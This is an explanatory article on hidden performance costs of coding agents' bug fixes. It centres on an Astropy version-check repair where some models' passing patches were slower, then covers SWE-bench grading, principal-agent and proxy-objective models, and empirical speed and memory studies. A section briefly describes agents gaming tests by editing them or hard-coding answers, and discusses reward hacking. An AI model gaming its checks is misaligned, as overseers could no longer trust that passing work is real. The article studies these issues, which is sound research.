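# Unmeasured side effects when coding agents optimize for a narrow task objective

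## What is a hidden side effect of a code change?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits it and runs commands to complete a software task. Its overseer is whoever sets the task or accepts the work, such as a developer, a reviewer or a company, or sometimes only an automated check. The overseer usually judges the agent on one result, the task objective, which tends to be that the bug is gone and the tests pass. A change can meet that objective and still make the software slower, use more memory or electricity, or be harder to maintain. If no check measures the harm, it enters the codebase without anyone deciding to accept it. Slowdowns are among the easier harms to measure, and a small repair to an astronomy library shows how a change can introduce one.

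### One bug, three repairs

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, has a helper function called *minversion* that returns true if an installed Python module is at least as new as a version the caller specifies. Comparing versions is simple for one like 1.21.0 but awkward for one with letters in it, such as 0.12dev, a development version that precedes 0.12.

*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the function's history. The function originally compared versions with pkg_resources, a large packaging module, and used a lighter tool called LooseVersion as a fallback. Before passing a version string to LooseVersion, the code cut it down to its leading numbers. To reduce loading time, a developer then opened a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase, which reviewers merge or reject) that dropped pkg_resources and relied on LooseVersion alone. According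 to Setuptools' *Package Discovery and Resource Access using pkg_resources*, the module is slow because it is designed to scan the whole Python environment for metadata, and its maintainers could not fix the slowness.

Peng and colleagues report that this pull request, number 7647, cut the time to import Astropy from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. Astropy's *Full Changelog* lists it among the performance improvements in version 3.1, released in December 2018, and attributes the speedup to "more cautious use of the standard library". Since pkg_resources is not in the standard library, part of the speedup may have come from other imports the developers trimmed at the same time.

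The pull request also deleted the line that reduced version strings to their numbers. The line looked redundant because a quick check during review had shown that LooseVersion could compare 3.0dev0 with 3.0dev1. But LooseVersion splits each version into numbers and words and compares them piece by piece, and Python can't order a number relative to a word. Comparing 0.12.2 with 0.12dev therefore raises an error when it reaches "2" and "dev". No test covered this case. Pull request 7671 restored the line and added 0.12dev to the test.

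This repair later became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades coding agents on real bugs. Peng and colleagues gave it to four models, each running as a coding agent in the same software: Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The models and the original developer produced three different repairs between them, all of which passed the test. The researchers then ran the test in a long loop and measured how many processor instructions and seconds it took with each repair.

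| Source of the fix | Repair | Instructions (billions) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, DeepSeek | Restores the deleted line and stays with LooseVersion | 48.8 | 3.97 |
| Claude | Tries LooseVersion, turns to pkg_resources if that raises an error | 64.9 | 5.49 |
| GPT, Qwen | Uses pkg_resources for every comparison | 103.4 | 9.15 |

The least efficient repair uses 2.1 times as many instructions as the most efficient one, and both of the less efficient repairs bring back the module that the developers had removed.

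The 2.1 ratio comes from a case that Peng and colleagues chose to dissect, and most of the differences they found elsewhere were far smaller. The totals cover repeated runs of the test, with a median of 16,000 across the study's cases. If this case was near the median, the slowest repair takes about a third of a millisecond longer per run than the fastest, and each run makes six comparisons. That difference won't be noticeable in a program that checks one version when it starts, but it might be in one that calls the function inside a busy loop. The ratio is the same for both programs and doesn't reflect how often real users call the function.

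The size of the slowdown also depends on the inputs. Of the six version strings in the test, only 0.12dev triggers the error, so Claude's repair falls back on pkg_resources for one comparison in six. On ordinary version numbers it doesn't use the module, and because it also skips the trimming step, it could be slightly faster than the developer's fix. GPT's and Qwen's repairs, by contrast, slow down comparisons that already worked.

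The ratio excludes loading time, which the developers had set out to improve, because the researchers' warm-up runs load any needed modules before the counting starts. The 2.1 therefore measures the work of comparing versions, whereas the 0.12 seconds saved in 2018 was time spent loading code. Peng and colleagues did not time the import of Astropy with the agents' repairs in place.

### What a passing test leaves open

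The grading that all three repairs passed is standard for this kind of benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each SWE-bench task pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. Each task has two sets of tests. The issue tests, which SWE-bench labels FAIL_TO_PASS, fail on the unrepaired code and must pass after the repair. The regression tests, labelled PASS_TO_PASS, pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards, to guard against breaking something unrelated. The agent gets the text of the bug report and the codebase but does not see the tests.

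SWE-bench grades an agent's patch automatically. According to its *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the harness prepares an isolated copy of the project, applies the patch, runs the tests and checks whether the patch resolves the issue. The *Evaluation Guide* defines "resolved" as making the required tests pass. The results listed in the guide don't include speed, memory or energy use.

Running time affects the result only if the whole evaluation of a task exceeds a time limit. EvalScope, a toolkit for running such benchmarks, gives each task 30 minutes, and SWE-bench counts a run that exceeds its limit as an error. A version comparison that takes a fraction of a millisecond could become a thousand times slower without coming close to 30 minutes.

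Some side effects go undetected because the tests are weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the graders run the test files that the original pull request modified, which may not cover everything a patch can affect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and reports that in 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, and many of these faults were tests that reject correct repairs.

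Better tests would fix those problems, but they would not have caught the return of pkg_resources. OpenAI describes a perfect test as one that fully verifies the function while staying "agnostic to specific unimportant implementation details". Such a test would rightly accept all three Astropy repairs, because they all handle the version string that caused the bug. A good functional test ignores which module does the comparing, but Astropy's developers cared enough about that detail to write a pull request about it.

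Agents can pass the same task with many different patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects agents' patches for 619 tasks and discards duplicates and near-duplicates. About 45 passing patches per task remain, and a pass-or-fail grader would give them all the same score.

Some benchmarks, including GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, measure speed. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that their graders need a workload, meaning the inputs and number of calls used to time a program. The graders run the original code, a reference patch and the agent's patch on that workload and compare the running times, which vary from run to run. But speed is the task objective in these benchmarks. When an agent's task is to fix a bug, the speed of its patch isn't measured unless its overseer adds that measurement.

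### Side effect, hidden cost, externality

A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of the task objective. It can be good, bad, neutral, or a mix of good and bad. Restoring pkg_resources made comparisons slower but made some of them more accurate. Suppose the installed version is 1.2b1, a beta, and a program requires at least 1.2rc1, the release candidate that comes after it. The developer's repair trims the requirement to 1.2, and LooseVersion then wrongly accepts the beta. With pkg_resources, the function correctly returns false. The test checks neither speed nor this case, so both effects went unrecorded.

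A side effect of a code change is hidden if it is harmful and none of the checks applied to the change measure it. It can be hidden in this sense even if the agent concealed nothing and the effect is easy to find. If Astropy's developers timed the function on every pull request, they would see the same slowdown before merging the change.

An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than those who set, do or accept the task. Hidden harms are often externalities, but either can occur without the other. A maintainer who times a patch, sees the slowdown and merges it anyway imposes an externality on users that isn't hidden. When a developer lets an agent slow down a private script and never times it, the slowdown is hidden but affects only the developer. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because measurement can expose a hidden harm, but an overseer who can see an externality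 may still have little reason to avoid it.

Programmers also use "side effect" more narrowly, to mean a change that a function makes to state outside itself, such as a file or a shared variable, in addition to returning a value. A comment in Astropy's code, visible in a patch that OpenAI reproduces, uses the term this way in the phrase "avoid creating info as a side effect". The two meanings are independent, so an agent can write a function that alters no outside state but still doubles the running time of the program that calls it.

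### Who bears the cost

The project's owner can lose the benefit of earlier work. Astropy announced version 3.1 as a release focused on performance, and merging GPT's or Qwen's repair would have undone some of the performance gain, at least for programs that call the function.

Users wait longer and, when their computer is unplugged, use more battery. An astronomer who runs many short scripts on a laptop reloads the same modules with each one. The extra work draws power, although energy use does not always rise in proportion to the number of instructions run.

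Slow code also slows the downstream projects that build on it. Ansible, a tool for configuring computers automatically, dropped the Python module pkg_resources after finding that importing it was the slowest part of Ansible's startup. Replying to a report on Python's bug tracker, barry (2018) said the module was probably the biggest contributor to slow starts in command-line programs.

The side effects of a code change can cause problems for maintainers years later. In February 2026, version 82 of setuptools removed its pkg_resources module. Michael (2026) reported at once on an OpenStack mailing list that the release broke a number of the project's builds.

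 is a Linux distribution that packages other projects' software, and Fedora Project's *Setuptools 82+* put the number of its packages that would fail to build after the upgrade at about 130, as of March 2026. Volunteers have to adapt each one or fall back on a deprecated compatibility package. A codebase containing GPT's or Qwen's repair would have joined the queue. In fairness to the agents, they were working on a snapshot from 2018, and the developers' choice has aged badly too: LooseVersion belonged to distutils, which has since left Python's standard library.

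Generating the extra electricity produces emissions that affect the public, but the amount is tiny for a single change of this size. If people import Astropy a million times a day and each import takes the full 0.12 seconds longer, the extra processor time is about 33 hours a day. Assuming a busy processor core draws 10 watts, that takes a third of a kilowatt-hour, roughly what a laptop uses in a working day.

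## Why would an agent that only has to pass tests impose costs elsewhere?

Nobody asked GPT or Qwen to slow down Astropy's version check, and the developer's faster repair passed the same test as theirs. Part of the explanation probably lies in how companies train coding agents. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard recipe. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. An attempt earns 1 if the final patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise:

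reward = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

Each o is 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one. Running time, memory and readability don't appear in the product, so a patch can worsen all three without changing the reward.

More refined rewards can also leave side effects unmeasured. Xu and colleagues' method gives extra weight to tests that few patches pass, but it still scores only test results. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, have the model compare its own attempts at a task and reward the better debugging, but this doesn't measure the resources the patch uses when it runs.

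Designers can include speed in a reward. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes long tasks in which an agent keeps building on its own code. When a step asks for faster code, the reward is c × v, where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the speedup beats a reference solution's. The reward for steps that ask for a new feature or a migration does not include v.

Two formal accounts, one from economics and one from AI research, work out what happens to the things a reward leaves out.

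### Paying for one task out of two

Economists call the person who sets the work the principal and the person who does it the agent. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. It starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise turn out more pieces of lower quality or, if inspectors check the quality, wear out the machines.

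In the simplest version of the model, the agent puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and its pay rises with measured performance at a rate α. A higher α reduces t₂ if the tasks are substitutes, meaning that work on one makes work on the other harder. It increases both t₁ and t₂ if the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes work on the other easier.

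When measurement is exact, the rate that serves the principal best is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces, where C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of t₂ rises with t₂. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 1, a unit of unmeasured work is worth 2, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. The best rate is then 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so the principal shouldn't pay for the measured task, even though it is valuable and easy to measure.

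Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for effort that moves freely between tasks. Suppose a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all his effort into finishing on time. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract is a flat fee. Work still gets done under a flat fee because, in the model, the builder does a certain amount without extra pay and divides it between tasks as the homeowner prefers.

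Their other remedies include giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers and restricting what a worker may do. They expect the heaviest restrictions where performance is hardest to measure. Restrictions carry over to code fairly directly. A rule against adding imports would have blocked all the repairs that brought back pkg_resources, along with the more accurate comparison of beta versions that came with them.

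A coding agent earns no wage, so the rest of the model has to be adapted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat an AI agent as if it divided limited effort among several dimensions of quality. The agent gives a dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w if the evaluation misses it. In these formulas, w is how much the overseer values the dimension, r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how far the agent's behavior is driven by the evaluation rather than by aims it has absorbed.

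Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the overseer would want, and generally puts in less. For example, if the overseer values correctness and efficiency equally, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort, the overseer would want an even split. But if the evaluation covers only correctness, rewarding it at its true value, and λ is one half, the agent's weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for efficiency, and it puts 80% of its effort into correctness.

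The proof depends on effort being scarce. That is reasonable if an efficient patch takes extra searching or profiling, but not if the fast patch and the slow one are equally easy to write. Astropy's fastest repair restored one deleted line, which takes almost no typing, though an agent may have to search to learn that the line existed. Wang and Huang also allow that effort on a measured dimension can benefit an unmeasured one. For example, an agent that works out exactly why LooseVersion fails is more likely to find the one-line repair.

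They also argue that giving an agent more tools widens the gap. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and each interacting pair adds another. Ten tools that all interact therefore add at least 55 dimensions, and twenty add at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of dimensions it covers falls toward zero. But this argument leaves out how much each dimension matters, and an overseer who measures the few that matter most might lose little by ignoring the rest.

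### Leaving something out of the objective

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in the same principal-agent family as a later model from AI research, presented by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In the later model, a person gives a robot an objective that can name only some of the attributes of the world the person values. This incomplete objective is called a proxy. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the omissions from such an objective to gaps in a legal contract, whose drafters also can't turn everything they intend into enforceable terms.

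Suppose two attributes share ten units of a resource, so that x + y = 10, and the true value is √x + √y. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before. An optimizer that starts at (1, 9) and maximizes only √x keeps moving resources from y to x.

| x | y | Proxy, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
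| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps at first because x was scarce. Past (5, 5), each step loses more than it gains. By (9, 1), the whole improvement is gone, and the last unit alone causes a loss of 0.84. The proxy rises at every step, so an overseer who watches only the proxy cannot see the turning point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute it is scored on. The result need not be a disaster. In the example, y stops at zero and the true value never drops below 3.16.

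Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for every value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, typically because every attribute has diminishing returns, as in the example. Second, an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Then, for any u, however low, pushing a continuous and strictly increasing proxy to its limit leaves the person with u or less, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

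Running time has no natural maximum, so the floor on speed can be very low. On a benchmark, the time limit sets it.

A pass-or-fail reward also fits the theorem badly because it isn't strictly increasing. If the proxy in the example is instead a reward of 1 whenever x is at least 4, every split from (4, 6) to (10, 0) earns the same reward, although the true value ranges from 4.47 down to 3.16. The optimizer might stop at (4, 6), where the true value is a nearly ideal 4.45. If it can also leave resources unused, it might end at (4, 0), where the true value is 2. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an agent either to keep sacrificing speed or memory after a bug fix passes or to protect them. The theorem applies better to a long training run, in which the average pass rate can keep climbing, or to a task that rewards every further gain in speed.

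Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. One is to have the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is safe but can be useless. At (1, 9), the robot can increase x only by reducing y, so holding y constant would leave it unable to move. The remedy is also hard to apply when nobody has listed the attributes. Impact measures, which penalize an agent according to how much it changes its surroundings, are meant to solve that problem.

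The other remedy is to update the proxy as the situation changes. This alone guarantees nothing, since the robot might destroy a lot of y for a small gain in x before anyone steps in. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can name the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource and replace the proxy before the robot goes too far. In the example, this means naming x at (1, 9) and stopping at (5, 5). Together, the two remedies converge on the best possible state. But updating the proxy assumes that the person can see the state of every attribute, which an overseer can't do when a cost is hidden.

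### Neglect, habit and trade-off

In both models, the agent gives up something unmeasured to gain something measured. An agent can also write a slow patch without gaining anything from the slowness, and the two cases produce different measurements.

Neglect means nothing selects for or against the attribute. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, document a parallel in trained models. They varied arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and obtained models with equally good scores that behaved differently when tested on something the score ignored. If coding agents neglect speed, their passing patches should vary in the same way, some faster than a reference and some slower. Astropy's three repairs would fit this, although one bug can't establish a pattern.

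Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disturb a state of affairs that may already reflect what people want. For example, if developers have tuned a function for speed, most careless edits will slow it down. Comparing agents' patches with human patches for the same bug partly corrects for this, since the humans had to change the code too.

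A habit is a learned coding style that happens to have unwanted side effects. For example, a model might fall back on a heavier library whenever it is unsure of a lighter one. Training on test results can strengthen such a style even when it isn't needed to pass, because the reward makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including the parts that contributed nothing. Xu and colleagues cite work on competitive programming in which rewarding the share of tests passed may have reinforced brute-force methods. If habit is the cause, the same model should produce the same kind of side effect on task after task, even when the task is easy or has no tests.

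If two coding styles earn the same reward during training, chance may leave one model with a habit that causes few side effects and another with a habit that causes many. Side effects would then vary between models but stay steady within each, so researchers who sample one model many times could mistake an accident of its training for a general tendency of coding agents.

In a trade-off, the agent sacrifices some of the omitted attribute to do better on the measured one. It might store results in memory to save time, or skip profiling to leave more of its budget for passing the tests. The losses should grow with optimization pressure, for example as the agent trains longer, makes more attempts or faces a harder target. The omitted attribute itself should be tracked, because the true value can be misleading early on. In the worked example, the true value rises for the first half of the way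 even though y falls from the start. If the two attributes are complements, a possibility Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for, more pressure should improve both.

Even a reward for speed can let an agent speed up some functions at the expense of others. *Multi-step SWE* averages the speedups of individual functions with a geometric mean but counts any slowdown as no change. Suppose an agent makes one of two functions four times faster and the other ten times slower. The score is a twofold speedup. If the slowdown counted, the mean would be 0.63, a net slowdown.

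More than one mechanism can affect the same patch, but it is useful to distinguish them because they call for different remedies. If the cause is neglect, the agent can already produce passing patches with fewer side effects, and the overseer can slightly favor them without losing correctness. If the cause is habit, an instruction or retraining may correct it. If there is a trade-off, the overseer has to decide how much of the measured result to give up to reduce the side effects.

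### Cheating on the tests is a different problem

An agent games its objective when it makes the tests pass without doing the task, perhaps by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. Amodei and colleagues distinguish this from causing side effects with the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot causes a side effect if it knocks over a vase because that gets the cleaning done faster, and it games its objective if it switches off its vision so that it can't find any mess.

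Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a real case of cheating in a footnote. In 1989 a school caught a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who had given students answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. A teacher who drops creative writing to drill basic skills still teaches those skills. The Astropy repairs resemble drilling rather than cheating, because they all fix the bug.

Terminology here is not settled. Wang and Huang use "reward hacking" for any shift of effort toward what the evaluation covers, which would include a patch that solves the task honestly but runs slowly. They treat degrading the evaluation itself as a separate regime, and only conjecture about when it would begin. The difference matters to an overseer because stricter functional tests can expose cheating but not slowness.

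### Do models inherit care from people?

One objection is that coding models may tend, to some extent, to write fast, clear code even without a reward for it. They learn from code that people wrote and from people's judgments of their answers, and programmers often care about speed and clarity.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) formalizes a related idea. Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room, so the robot can infer that she took care not to break it. In a simulation, a robot that followed only the stated reward walked through the vase, while one that made this inference went around it. The inference also allowed helpful side effects that a penalty on all change would discourage, such as putting a new battery in a toy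 train.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it, so the robot broke it. The same problem arises in codebases. Astropy's developers removed pkg_resources for speed, but an agent can't infer this from its absence in the code, because a codebase lacks many modules that nobody ever considered. The agent would have to read the project's history, which includes the pull request that removed the module.

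Both effort models allow for inherited care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without being paid for it. In Wang and Huang's formula, care is the share 1 − λ, and the distortion disappears as λ approaches zero. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without the evaluation.

Models may learn from human code to care about more than passing tests, but whether that prevents side effects depends on their cause. When the cause is neglect, a fast patch and a slow one earn the same reward, so even a faint preference for the fast one can settle the choice, and the objection that models inherit care is strong. The objection is weaker when the cause is habit, because people also write slow code and a model can learn that from them too. In a trade-off, care and the reward favor different choices, and further training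 on tests may weaken the care because nothing in the reward maintains it.

A model can also learn concern for a problem from people only if they noticed the problem. A reviewer can see a needless loop and object to it, and a model can learn from the objection. Electricity use is less visible, so human code and comments probably show less concern for it. Even a model that prefers fast code has to recognize the slow option, and the line that imports pkg_resources gives no sign that the module is slow.

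## Does agent-written code that passes its tests run slower or use more memory?

When current agents fix the same bugs as human developers, their patches run about as fast on average. A few patches are much slower, and the tests don't show which ones. The results are less reassuring for programs that handle large inputs and for code that stays in production for months, but that evidence either comes from older models or doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the work people give it. Researchers have studied memory use much less than speed.

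### How often people slow code down

Human developers slow software down too, so agents' results need to be compared with theirs. In *An Exploratory Study of Performance Regression Introducing Code Changes*, Chen and Shang (2017) measured 1,126 commits (saved sets of changes) from Hadoop, a system for processing data on many computers, and 135 from RxJava, a Java library for handling streams of events. They ran each relevant test 30 times and counted a performance regression if any test got clearly worse on any of five measures: response time, processor use, memory use, data read and data written. They found regressions in 243 of the Hadoop commits (21.6%) and 91 of the RxJava commits (67.4%).

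The two rates differ partly because each RxJava commit had more chances to show a regression. Chen and Shang ran all 76 of RxJava's speed benchmarks on each commit, but ran only the Hadoop tests whose names matched the changed files. Even if a commit changed nothing, a statistical test at the usual 5% level would flag about two of 76 benchmarks as slower. The 91 RxJava commits averaged about 15 slower benchmarks each, so chance doesn't account for most of them. But all 91 also made other benchmarks faster, and the faster results slightly outnumbered the slower ones. The Hadoop rate drops to 8.3% if only response time is counted.

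Of the Hadoop commits with regressions, 72% were bug fixes, the same kind of work SWE-bench gives agents. Chen and Shang examined 680 regressions by hand and judged that developers could have avoided or reduced only 85 of them. Correct code often has to do more than the broken code it replaces. For example, a lock that stops two threads from changing the same data at once also makes one of them wait.

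In *An Empirical Study on Method-Level Performance Evolution in Open-Source Java Projects*, Shahedi, Gyambrah and colleagues (2025) provide a newer baseline that also counts improvements. They measured 1,499 changes to individual methods in 15 projects. Of these, 18.5% slowed the method down, 14.2% sped it up and the rest made no measurable difference. Changes to an algorithm were more likely to affect speed in either direction, with 33.9% making the method slower and 25.6% making it faster. To show how a sensible edit can slow code down, the researchers added protection against missing values to a method that totals customers' orders, which raised its running time from 50 to 84 milliseconds.

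Both baselines compare code before and after a change. For an agent's bug fix, a fairer comparison is with a person's fix for the same bug.

### Different fixes for the same bug

The three Astropy repairs come from a larger study by Peng and colleagues that makes this comparison, beginning with 1,000 tasks. Half came from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and half from SWE-bench-Live, which keeps adding recent bugs so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. As with Astropy, the workload was each task's issue test, run repeatedly.

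The researchers dropped many tasks because their tests were unsuitable. They excluded 368 tasks with more than one issue test, 87 whose test they could not run repeatedly, and 206 whose test read or wrote files or used the network. Each of the four models solved between 81% and 87% of the remaining 339 tasks. After the researchers merged patches that differed only in comments or layout, 262 tasks had at least two distinct correct patches, counting the developer's. On 38 of those tasks, the four models and the developer each wrote a different correct patch.

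Each patch went through five rounds of measurement, each repeating the test until even the fastest patch had run for several seconds. On 110 of the 262 tasks (42%), the patches differed in instruction count by more than the variation between rounds could plausibly explain. On 91 tasks (35%), they differed in running time. If all the patches had been equal, the statistical test would have flagged about 13 tasks by chance. The 42% includes tasks on which an agent's patch executed fewer instructions than the developer's.

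Most of the differences are tiny. Peng and colleagues measure the spread among a task's patches as their standard deviation divided by their mean. The median spread is 0.21% for instructions and 0.59% for running time. A single patch typically varies more than that from one round to the next (0.27% and 0.82%), but averaging five rounds makes such small gaps detectable. On one task from xarray, a Python library for labeled data, the five patches split into two groups that used different strategies, and the test could separate the groups even though the spread was only 0.075%.

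A few tasks have very large differences. The mean spread in instructions is 3.13%, about 15 times the median, and the largest is 133%.

The table compares each model's patches with the developers' patches. The instruction counts are averages over the 211 tasks that all four models solved, shown as a percentage of the developer's count, and lower is better. The last three columns count patches for every task that the given model solved out of the 262.

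| Model | Tasks solved (of 339) | Instructions, developer = 100% | Fewer instructions | More instructions | Identical patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 87.3% | 99.33% | 84 | 86 | 82 |
| Qwen | 83.2% | 100.71% | 78 | 80 | 87 |
| GPT | 82.0% | 98.93% | 95 | 78 | 64 |
| DeepSeek | 81.4% | 99.07% | 100 | 83 | 57 |

Each model's average is within 1.1% of the developers'. Even on the tasks where the patches detectably differ, the averages are between 97.5% and 101.7% of the developers'. Across those 110 tasks, 154 of the four models' patches use fewer instructions than the developer's, 156 use more and 101 are identical.

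This near-even split is consistent with neglect, in which nothing selects for or against speed. A general habit of writing slow code would produce more slower patches than faster ones, and the combined results for the four models don't show that. The agents could still have narrower habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, because these effects would cancel out and Peng and colleagues did not sort the patches by type of inefficiency. They also did not vary how hard the agents had to work to pass the tests, so their results can't rule out a trade-off between speed and passing.

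Peng and colleagues put more weight on the rankings, which they call nearly reversed. Claude solved the most tasks but came third on speed, while GPT and DeepSeek solved the fewest and came first and second. The researchers conclude that solving tasks and writing fast patches are independent abilities. That is a safer conclusion than an inverse relationship, because with only four models, two unrelated rankings would come out at least this reversed about one time in five. GPT also solved only two more tasks than DeepSeek and four fewer than Qwen, so a difference of a few tasks could reorder the three.

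The speed ranking is also fragile, because one extreme task can move an average. Qwen's repair for the Astropy task used 2.1 times as many instructions as the developer's. Without that task, Qwen's average would fall from 100.71% to about 100.35%, so a single helper function accounts for half of its apparent deficit. GPT, which made the same repair, would look slightly better than it already does. A model's average speed is therefore a poor guide for an overseer judging its next patch, because the difference is usually too small to matter but an occasional patch doubles the number of instructions a function uses.

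### What the issue tests leave out

These measurements probably understate how much the patches differ. An issue test prepares some data, calls the repaired code and checks the result, and the preparation and checking normally take the same time for every patch. If the repaired code takes up a tenth of the test's running time, a patch that doubles that time makes the test only 10% slower. Some repairs also store a result on the first call and reuse it on later ones, so thousands of repetitions barely exercise them.

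Excluding tests that touch files or the network removed many tasks from projects such as Django, a framework for building websites, and Sphinx, which generates documentation. A patch that makes needless database queries could slow a website badly, and this method would not measure the slowdown. All the remaining code is in Python, and all the patches come from one agent framework.

About two-thirds of the 339 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests. Tests that are too strict may have rejected unusually fast or slow patches, and tests that are too weak may have accepted patches that are fast because they skip necessary work. The filtering removed some broken tasks, including a Sphinx task whose developer's own patch doesn't produce the expected output, but it wasn't designed to find weak tests.

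Models may also have memorized older fixes, which would make their patches look more like the developers'. Claude's patch matched the developer's on 48% of the SWE-bench tasks it solved but only 26% of the newer SWE-bench-Live tasks. Peng and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the newer tasks are harder and allow a wider range of solutions. Qwen's match rate rose from 40% to 56%, which neither explanation predicts. The share of tasks with detectable differences in instructions is almost the same on both benchmarks, at 43% and 41%, so that result doesn't depend on the older benchmark.

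### Small programs, large inputs

Issue tests usually run on small inputs, and some inefficiencies appear only on large ones. *Performance analysis of AI-generated code* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the prime factors of a number. The human-written version stops searching at the square root of the number, since any remaining factor must be prime. Several AI systems wrote versions that search up to the number itself. For a prime near one million, these versions do about a million divisions instead of a thousand. On a test that factors 8 or 70, both kinds finish instantly.

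Li and colleagues had four systems write short, standalone programs from descriptions, then compared the programs that passed their tests with reference solutions. The systems, which are now old, were GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types; Copilot Chat running OpenAI's GPT-4.1; and two small open models, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The tasks also differed from an agent's usual work because they involved no existing codebase to read or preserve.

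HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python exercises, and EvalPerf consists of tasks with computation-heavy inputs. Each cell of the table shows the share of passing programs that ran slower than the reference, followed by the share that used more memory.

| System | HumanEval | MBPP | EvalPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 28%, 7% | 17%, 8% | 72%, 35% |
| CodeLlama | 13%, 2% | 16%, 7% | 74%, 44% |
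| DeepSeek-Coder | 32%, 10% | 14%, 5% | 77%, 38% |
| Copilot Chat | 33%, 30% | 47%, 33% | 75%, 36% |

The jump on EvalPerf has two causes, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Heavy inputs expose slow algorithms, and Li and colleagues used the most efficient available solution to each task as the reference. About three-quarters of the programs therefore fell short of the best solution, but most human programmers might too.

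The table also leaves out programs that outperform the reference, so programs that varied evenly around the reference could produce many entries without being slower on average. The threshold for a slowdown depends on how consistently one program's runs take longer than the other's, so a program that is always 0.5% slower counts the same as one that is always 50% slower. Chen and Shang's threshold has a similar weakness because it divides each difference by the variation between runs. Comparing these percentages with the Hadoop rate doesn't show whether AI systems are better or worse than people.

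The memory figures are useful because Peng and colleagues did not measure memory use, which speed predicts poorly. In the Hadoop commits, Chen and Shang found more memory regressions than response-time regressions (138 commits against 93), and the correlation between the sizes of the two effects was only 0.04. An agent's code could therefore run as fast as the developers' code on the same tasks and still use more memory. Among the older systems, code from three used more memory than the reference on at most a tenth of the short exercises, while Copilot Chat's code did so on about a third.

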